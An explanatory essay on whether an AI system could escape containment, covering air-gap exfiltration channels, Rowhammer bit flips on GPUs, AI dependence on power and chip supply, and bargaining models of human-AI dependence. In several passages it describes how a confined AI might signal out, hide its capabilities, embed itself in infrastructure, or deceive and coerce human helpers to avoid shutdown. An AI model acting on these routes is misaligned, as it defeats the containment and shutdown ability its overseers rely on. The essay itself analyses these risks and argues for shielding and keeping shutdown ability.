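Argument B assumes that there are ways around people's countermeasures that nobody has imagined. A few of these might rely on physical effects in the computer itself. Engineers design chips using a simplified model, in which each wire carries a 0 or a 1 and a component affects only the components it is wired to. A real chip also warms up, gives off radio waves and leaks a little charge from one part to the next. Engineers try to keep these effects small enough to ignore. But if somebody searches for a design by testing thousands on a real chip, the search can find one that works because of an effect the model leaves out.

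An unintended physical channel is an effect of a device, such as heat or radio emission, that carries information or influence its designers did not plan for. If people cut an AI system off from every network, a channel like this might be its only way to send information or exert influence outside.

### A circuit that used unconnected parts

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search of this kind at the University of Sussex. The search used a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconfigure by loading new bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip, with no clock and no outside components. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell responds within a few billionths of a second,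 while the tones repeat tens of thousands of times more slowly.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. A computer generated 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each and loaded them onto the chip in turn. It tested each one with ten half-second tones and scored how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. It kept the best configuration and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly altering the better performers.

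The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, it switched cleanly between the two voltages, and continuing to generation 5,000 brought no visible improvement. Reaching generation 4,100 took about 205,000 trials of five seconds each, or 12 days of continuous testing.

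To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as possible constant without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 had to stay active. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, although that cell's result was not passed to any other part of it. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

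The circuit worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures during the search, centred on about 31°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. On a different part of the same chip, the best circuit performed about 7% worse. Another circuit from the final 50 was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of the search restored perfect performance. Thompson worried that the circuit might fail on another chip of the same type, but the experiment did not test that. He proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that the search would favour designs that worked on all of them.

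### A radio that nobody designed

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, describes another search at Sussex that had an even stranger result. Layzell was trying to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, but it had none of the capacitors that engineers normally use to set an oscillator's timing. Ten of the 20 runs came within 1% of the target frequency.

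Some circuits got high scores without producing the steady oscillation Layzell wanted. They were picking up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. They scored well because Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started, and because each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, during which the stray signal looked steady enough.

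The successful oscillators also depended heavily on their surroundings. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron, though they worked again after being reloaded. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through the instrument.

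Bird and Layzell argue that a search in simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the effects a programmer puts into it. They simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, and the simulated ones still failed to oscillate. Similarly, an AI system that knew a great deal of physics couldn't learn every quirk of the machine it was running on just by thinking about it, and would have to do experiments.

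Such results are also rare. Bird and Layzell could name only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor in a comparable way. Gordon Pask demonstrated it in 1958, using metal threads that grew in a dish of iron solution. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, evolved hardware still has no mainstream use. Engineers already use the small differences between chips to identify each one, which could help with the chip registers and authorisation schemes that some researchers propose.

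### Memory that changes when a program reads its neighbour

Ordinary computers have unplanned physical effects too. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that reading one row over and over can flip some of the bits in the rows beside it.

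The effect is now called Rowhammer. *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary of the work, reports that 110 of 129 memory modules had the problem, including every one from 2012 and 2013. The oldest affected module dated from 2010. Manufacturers had been making the cells smaller and packing them closer together, which made it harder to keep them from affecting one another.

Computers keep programs apart by controlling which parts of memory each one may use. Rowhammer undermines this because a program that only reads its own memory can change data belonging to another program. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, stresses that people can produce these changes predictably, so they are a security problem as well as a source of random faults.

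Manufacturers added defences, and researchers repeatedly got around them. The memory also became easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in one generation of computer memory to 10,000 in the next. In September 2025, The Hacker News reported that researchers from ETH Zürich and Google had flipped bits in a still newer generation, despite its built-in protections, in an attack that took 109 seconds.

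*GPUHammer* also reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, Nvidia's A6000. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found only eight flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single one could cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model by 56% to 80%. One flip can do this much damage because, in a common two-byte number format, changing one particular bit multiplies a small parameter by 65,536, which turns 0.01 into about 655.

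In 2026, several teams took over a whole computer by damaging data on its GPU. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes two such attacks. Both work only if a protection that limits the GPU's access to main memory is off, as it is by default. A third attack, GPUBreach, worked with the protection on. Google does not seem to have been very alarmed. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that the company offered the discoverers $600, though it sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome.

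The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia models, compared with 16 to 758 in the earlier GPU attacks. Nvidia's recommended defence was error correction, which repairs one wrong bit in a small group and detects two. The new attack flipped two bits in the same group 387 times and three bits twice. With error correction on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until somebody reset it. The researchers could also still give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

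All four are workstation GPUs, which use a different type of memory from the A100 and H100, so the result does not show that servers running leading models have the same weakness. Researchers with specialised test equipment have flipped bits in an older version of data-centre GPU memory, so this type of memory is probably not immune. A Rowhammer attacker must also run its own code on the machine. An AI agent that writes and runs programs could do that, but a model that only produces text has very little control over which rows of memory the GPU reads.

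### Signals from computers with no network

Organisations with valuable secrets sometimes keep a computer off every network. The computer still gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and software running on it can vary these to send a message.

Mordechai Guri, a security researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has measured many such channels, often with colleagues. The table gives results from his papers *AirHopper* (2014), *BitWhisper* (2015), *Fansmitter* (2016), *AIR-FI* (2020) and *RAMBO* (2024). The last two columns show how long it would take, at each paper's fastest rate, to send a 256-bit encryption key or the 14 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model.

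| Paper | What carries the signal | Range | Fastest rate | Time to send a key | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AirHopper* | Radio waves from the display | 7 metres | 480 bits per second | Half a second | 7 years |
| *BitWhisper* | Heat | 40 centimetres | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 1.6 million years |
| *Fansmitter* | Fan noise | 8 metres | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 14,000 years |
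| *AIR-FI* | Radio waves from memory, at Wi-Fi frequencies | Several metres | 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 35 years |
| *RAMBO* | Radio waves from memory | 7 metres | 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 3.5 years |

All of these channels are too slow for a capable model to copy itself out of a room in a useful time. Copying Kimi K3, at half a byte per parameter, would take about 355 years at the fastest rate in the table. Sending a password or a short set of instructions would take far less time, and might be enough to get help from outside.

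A receiver would also have to be within range of the signal. In these experiments, the researchers controlled both the isolated computer and the receiver. An AI system without a human accomplice would first have to take over a nearby phone or computer, and if it could do that, it would already have a way out of the isolated computer.

### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Physicists could explain all the effects described so far, at least in outline. Yudkowsky (2015) suggests in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a superintelligence might also use facts that people don't know at all. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but if somebody showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect cold air from it.

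An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. It then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. To see why a sketch of this design would work, a person would need to know how pressure affects temperature. A related article, *strong uncontainability*, moves the example to the tenth century and adds that the person would also need to know how electricity can drive a compressor.

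The air conditioner example shows that a plan can work even when the people looking at it can't see why. It is weaker evidence that a confined system could come up with such a plan, because the inventors of air conditioning had centuries of other people's experiments to draw on, while a newly built AI system would start with roughly the knowledge people already have. An eleventh-century guard could also have smashed the air conditioner without understanding how it worked.

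Yudkowsky gives another example that is closer to confinement. No program, however intelligent, can beat a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. But he imagines one using its transistors as a radio, getting onto the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. Guri's experiments show that the radio is possible over a few metres, but getting onto the internet would require a receiver already set up to pick up the signal.

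### How big would the surprise have to be?

These examples involve three grades of surprise, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The mildest case is a known effect put to a new use. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that changing electric currents give off radio waves, so *AirHopper* needed no new science. Researchers have found so many channels of this sort that a much better researcher could very likely find more.

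Some effects are more surprising because people had overlooked them, even though known physics can explain them. Rowhammer is the best example. Physicists understood how charge leaks, but before 2014 nobody had shown publicly that a program could use this leakage to change another program's data on most recent memory modules. Thompson's unconnected cells are probably another example. There is good evidence that such effects exist, but there are fewer examples, and people found these by experimenting on real hardware.

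New physics would be the biggest surprise, but the only support for it here is a historical analogy. *strong uncontainability* asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. The question is reasonable, but physicists have tested today's laws far more thoroughly than anyone in the tenth century tested theirs. The physicist Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that the laws underlying everyday phenomena are completely known. He expects new particles and forces to be discovered, but not to change how ordinary matter behaves in everyday conditions, since anything that did so noticeably would already have shown up in experiments. A computer in a data centre operates well within those conditions.

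Known laws can also rule things out for any system, however intelligent. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. *We'd Lose*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the objections the book answers, including that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. That objection works against new physics but not against milder surprises such as Rowhammer, which violated an assumption people had made about memory but no physical law.

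### Could a confined system use such effects?

These examples fall far short of an escape from an isolated computer. The searches at Sussex could rearrange the circuit itself, which software on an ordinary chip can't do. Commercial computers also keep many of the usual engineering constraints that the experiment behind the evolved radio dropped, and Bird noted in a later paper that the radio was possible only because the experiment dropped them.

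The searches also needed constant feedback. In Thompson's experiment, an instrument measured every attempt, and even a slight improvement raised the score. Earlier experiments that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed. A system trying to signal from a sealed room would get even less feedback, because unless something answered, it couldn't tell whether an attempt had come close. It could practise Rowhammer much more easily, since a program can check its own memory for flipped bits. If it had access to many machines, it could also look for effects that worked on all of them, much as Thompson proposed.

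Distance and shielding reduce what any signal can carry. The maximum rate of a noisy channel, in bits per second, is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the power of the signal at the receiver and *N* is the power of the noise. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, *C* is roughly proportional to *S*. In open space, *S* falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver ten times farther away can get at most about a hundredth as much information. A metal enclosure that lets through a millionth of the signal cuts the maximum by a factor of about a million. Guri's results are probably well short of these limits, so a smarter system might send data considerably faster than *RAMBO* did, but it could not exceed *C*.

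It is hard to control which bits flip, and many flips would do nothing useful or crash the machine. People could also require two separate computers to agree before anything left the room. If an attack had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right error in each computer, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it in both.

Supporters of Argument B can reply that engineers design defences against the channels they already know about. Nobody could have designed a defence specifically for Rowhammer before it was discovered, and even afterwards researchers got past the protections built into newer memory and then past the error correction that Nvidia recommended.

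But some defences work even if nobody knows which channel the system will use. A metal enclosure weakens radio waves from any component, and distance weakens nearly every kind of signal. Defenders who worry about unknown channels should therefore rely more on these general barriers than on fixes for particular attacks.

*Strong uncontainability* raises the question of how confident people could reasonably be that they had contained an AI system with no rich output channel, "more like 20% or 80%". For a well-shielded computer with no accomplice nearby, the experiments so far seem to support the higher figure, though none of them involved a superintelligence. But nobody runs a leading model that way, because an isolated model is of little use to customers. A system that can talk to millions of people and run code on internet-connected machines doesn't need unusual physical effects to get out.

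## What a system would need from human industry

An AI system that escaped its operators would still depend on people for electricity, cooling, chips and repairs. Sceptics argue that a system that destroyed humanity or openly fought it would therefore soon stop running. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calls killing everyone "suicide" for the AI. If everyone suddenly died, nobody would be left to run the power stations.

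How soon the system would stop depends on what fails first.

### Power and cooling

Without people to run the power stations, electricity would probably fail within a day or so. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, drew on long experience in power-station control rooms to estimate how long North American plants would run unattended. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) gives similar estimates for backup generators and for small local grids powered by solar or wind with batteries.

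| Source of power | Time it would run unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | 12–18 hours | Alarms that need an operator, and empty coal bunkers |
| Gas plant | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear plant | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator |
| Hydroelectric plant | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |
| Most of the US and Canadian grid | About 24 hours | Plants that fail and bring down others |
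| Diesel backup generator | 1–2 days | Lack of fuel and maintenance |
| Small solar or wind grid with batteries | Days to years | Worn-out parts |

Una wrote when coal supplied half of US electricity. That share is now much smaller, but this probably changes the answer little, because a few failures can spread through the whole grid. In August 2003, a blackout shut down more than 265 power plants within hours, even though people were working to contain it. Cooling would stop with the power, since pumps and fans need electricity.

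A system that had prepared could run without the grid. A server big enough for one copy of a leading model draws roughly 14 kilowatts. Solar panels produce about a fifth of their rated power on average, so the server would need 70 kilowatts of panels, some more for cooling, and enough batteries for the night. The panels would fit on the roof of a large barn. A system with millions of copies would need whole power stations, and *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) notes that most of these need important equipment replaced regularly.

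### How long the chips would last

If a system had its own power, its chips would set the next limit. Failure counts published by companies that train large models give a rough estimate of how often chips fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 interruptions from GPU problems during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs at Meta, 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in GPU memory.

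220 / 16,000 = 1.4% of GPUs in 54 days

1.4% × 365 / 54 = about 9% a year

If 9% of the remaining GPUs fail each year and nobody replaces them, the fraction left after *t* years is 0.91 to the power *t*, which falls to half after about seven years. AI Impacts gives a similar figure, five to seven years, for a GPU's normal lifetime.

Newer figures are less consistent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 of Meta's GPUs, including 155 memory faults and 50 computing faults. The paper doesn't give the job's length, but it reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight GPUs in each server, the job would have lasted about 74 days, and about 3% of the GPUs would fail in a year. The paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. If GPU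 faults cause the same share of those failures, the annual rate is again 9%.

| Failure data | Failures per year | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,000 GPUs | 9% | 7 years |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 3% | 22 years |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 9% | 7 years |
| IBM, hardware in general | 22–46% | 1–3 years |

The IBM row comes from a failure rate of 2–5% a month that *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites. The rate seems to cover more than GPUs, and *ReviveMoE* adds that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

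All these estimates assume that every fault permanently disables a chip, which is too pessimistic. Some chips work again after a reset, and one bad machine can cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of corrupted data or numerical errors to just seven servers. On the other hand, Meta's GPUs were fairly new, and staff maintained them. Later generations aren't necessarily more reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), an H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100.

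A single copy would be much more fragile than the whole stock of chips. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the chance that all eight GPUs in a server last a year is only 47%, so a copy that needed all eight would probably need a spare server. But if the world has 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs, more than 2 million would still work after 20 years. The objection is right that a system relying on the grid would stop soon after people disappeared, but a small system with its own power and some spare servers might last for many years.

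### Why chips are so hard to replace

To last indefinitely, the system would have to make new chips, which is probably the hardest part of the supply chain to take over. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that one company dominates the design of AI chips and another dominates their manufacture, in factories that use equipment from other companies. The designer is Nvidia and the manufacturer is TSMC, in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and it relies on specialised suppliers to build them.

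A system that owned the machines would also need to know how to run them. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discusses this problem with Ajeya Cotra of METR in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable system could learn the rest by trial and error.

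AI Impacts adds that a system with long-term plans would be reckless to rely on skills it had never tested. It would have to practise making chips and maintaining a grid before it got rid of the people who do this work now, and people would notice that practice much more easily than a lie about its goals. This is a good argument against expecting a sudden attack, but it is less reassuring if people are asking AI systems to do this work anyway, because the practice would then look like ordinary business.

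### Hiding, hiring and waiting

So far, the objection mainly shows that a system shouldn't kill everyone too early. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer similarly lists the ability to carry on without people as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. But a system can avoid being shut down without killing anyone.

A system could stay hidden or make itself useful, and it could get electricity and repairs in the same ways it could get hardware, by paying for them, deceiving people or finding allies. AI Impacts objects that a system would need the cooperation of a great many people all over the world to keep chip production going. It would, but most of those people would only have to keep doing their jobs. A technician at a chip factory doesn't know where each chip will end up.

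A system could also make itself hard to do without. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks that savvy agents could embed themselves in power grids and financial systems so that people would be less able to switch them off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests remedies such as keeping independent backup systems, retaining human experts and testing the changeover in advance.

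Finally, the system could wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry and could order people to do what it needed. This answers an objection about extinction, but it assumes the system is already in control, and a system that was still hiding couldn't count on having that much time.

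### When could AI do without people?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. Such a population would need robots to maintain the power stations and data centres. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

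Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He wouldn't be surprised if AI systems were clever enough within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about robots.

In her 2026 conversation with Lee, Cotra said that companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agreed that they weren't yet very useful. She suspects the main problem is their software. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, particularly their hands, which lack the fine touch needed to pick up an object without crushing it. If companies made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, far fewer than the 100 million or a billion that Lee talks of needing.

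How long robots last matters as much as how many are made. A factory that makes 10,000 robots a year can keep 100,000 working if each lasts ten years, but only about 190 if each lasts a week. Lee therefore wants to know how often robots break and how much they cost to repair. He also recalls writing six years earlier that simple delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still haven't.

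Factories already use many specialised robots, but people do the work the robots don't. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because that is often cheaper than using a humanoid robot. He guesses that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly when something goes wrong. Cotra would like somebody to go through the whole supply chain, starting with TSMC, and count the steps that still need manual labour.

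Whether people could shut a system down may depend more on how many people it needs than on when it stops needing any. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. If that fell to a few thousand, a system could manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and the rest of humanity couldn't stop it by going on strike. The helpers might not need much skill, since an AI could watch through cameras on their heads and tell them what to do. Lee thinks AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are spread all over the world.

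Progress in robotics so far fits Lee's forecast of when AI would become fully self-sufficient better than Cotra's. But Cotra's idea of counting the people is useful whoever is right about the date. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) likewise argues that a machine industry in space would depend on Earth less and less over decades, with no single moment of independence.

### What dependence gives people

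While a system still needs human industry, it has a strong reason to avoid a war that would wreck the factories and power lines it relies on. That gives people time to find it, and may let them demand something in return for supplies.

Suppliers with the fewest competitors have the most leverage over an AI system. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to show that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another and none of them gains. A rogue system could move to another cloud company if one refused to serve it, but it would have no comparable alternative if TSMC stopped making chips. Cutting off new chips is the strongest option but also the slowest, because existing copies would keep running for years. Cutting their power would stop them at once, but people would need to know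 where they are.

### Would needing each other keep the peace?

Some people go further and expect mutual dependence to keep the relationship between people and AI good for both. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that "the machines will treat us kindly" because their existence depends on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, tested his idea with a model in which AI systems of one family share parameters and infrastructure, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. People then decide which systems to repair.

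In this model, AI systems that can't repair themselves can never drive the human population to zero. If people become scarce, they make fewer repairs, so faults reduce the number of AI systems and the pressure on people eases. That supports part of Butler's argument, although the human population could still decline. Dependence on repairs encourages helpful behaviour only if people repair the helpful systems first. If they repair everything, a selfish system gets the same benefit without the burden of helping.

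The protection can disappear once the systems can repair themselves. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point. In 52% of the runs, the AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one run, few early faults held the AI systems back, so they multiplied too quickly and the human population declined towards zero. The 52% depends on numbers that Lo and Zhao chose, so it isn't a forecast.

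Mohseni's model gives a condition for when an AI that cares nothing about people would still accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI:

*θ* < 1 − *x*

Here *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and *x* is the share of all resources that people need to keep human labour and institutions working and to have at least their old standard of living. If *x* is 20%, the AI gives up a fifth of its output by leaving people their share, so it gains from the deal only if it would produce less than 80% of its full output without them. Greater ability changes this only if the AI uses it to become independent of people, because otherwise it raises the AI's output with and without them by the same proportion.

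Even below the limit, an AI with much more bargaining power than people could pay them just enough to keep them working, which might be less than they had before. Above the limit, people could fare as horses did. Farmers fed horses while they needed their work, but most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

An AI that no longer needed people would still want land and energy if its goals were open-ended, and people need those too. It wouldn't have to start a war to get them, because it could outbid people. Mohseni accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs.

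The relationship between people and an AI may become unstable well before the AI stops depending on them. If people expect the AI to need them less each year, they have a reason to stop it while they still can, even if both sides would gain from continuing. The AI then has a reason to hide how capable it has become, and in Mohseni's model even an AI that cares about people can have this reason. A binding promise about future treatment would help, but somebody would have to enforce it against an AI that might later outwit them.

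When *θ* reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if they can do enough damage to it. In the example with *x* at 20%, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. Shutting down many of its copies would be one way to do such damage, so mutual dependence is a poor reason to neglect the ability to shut them down.
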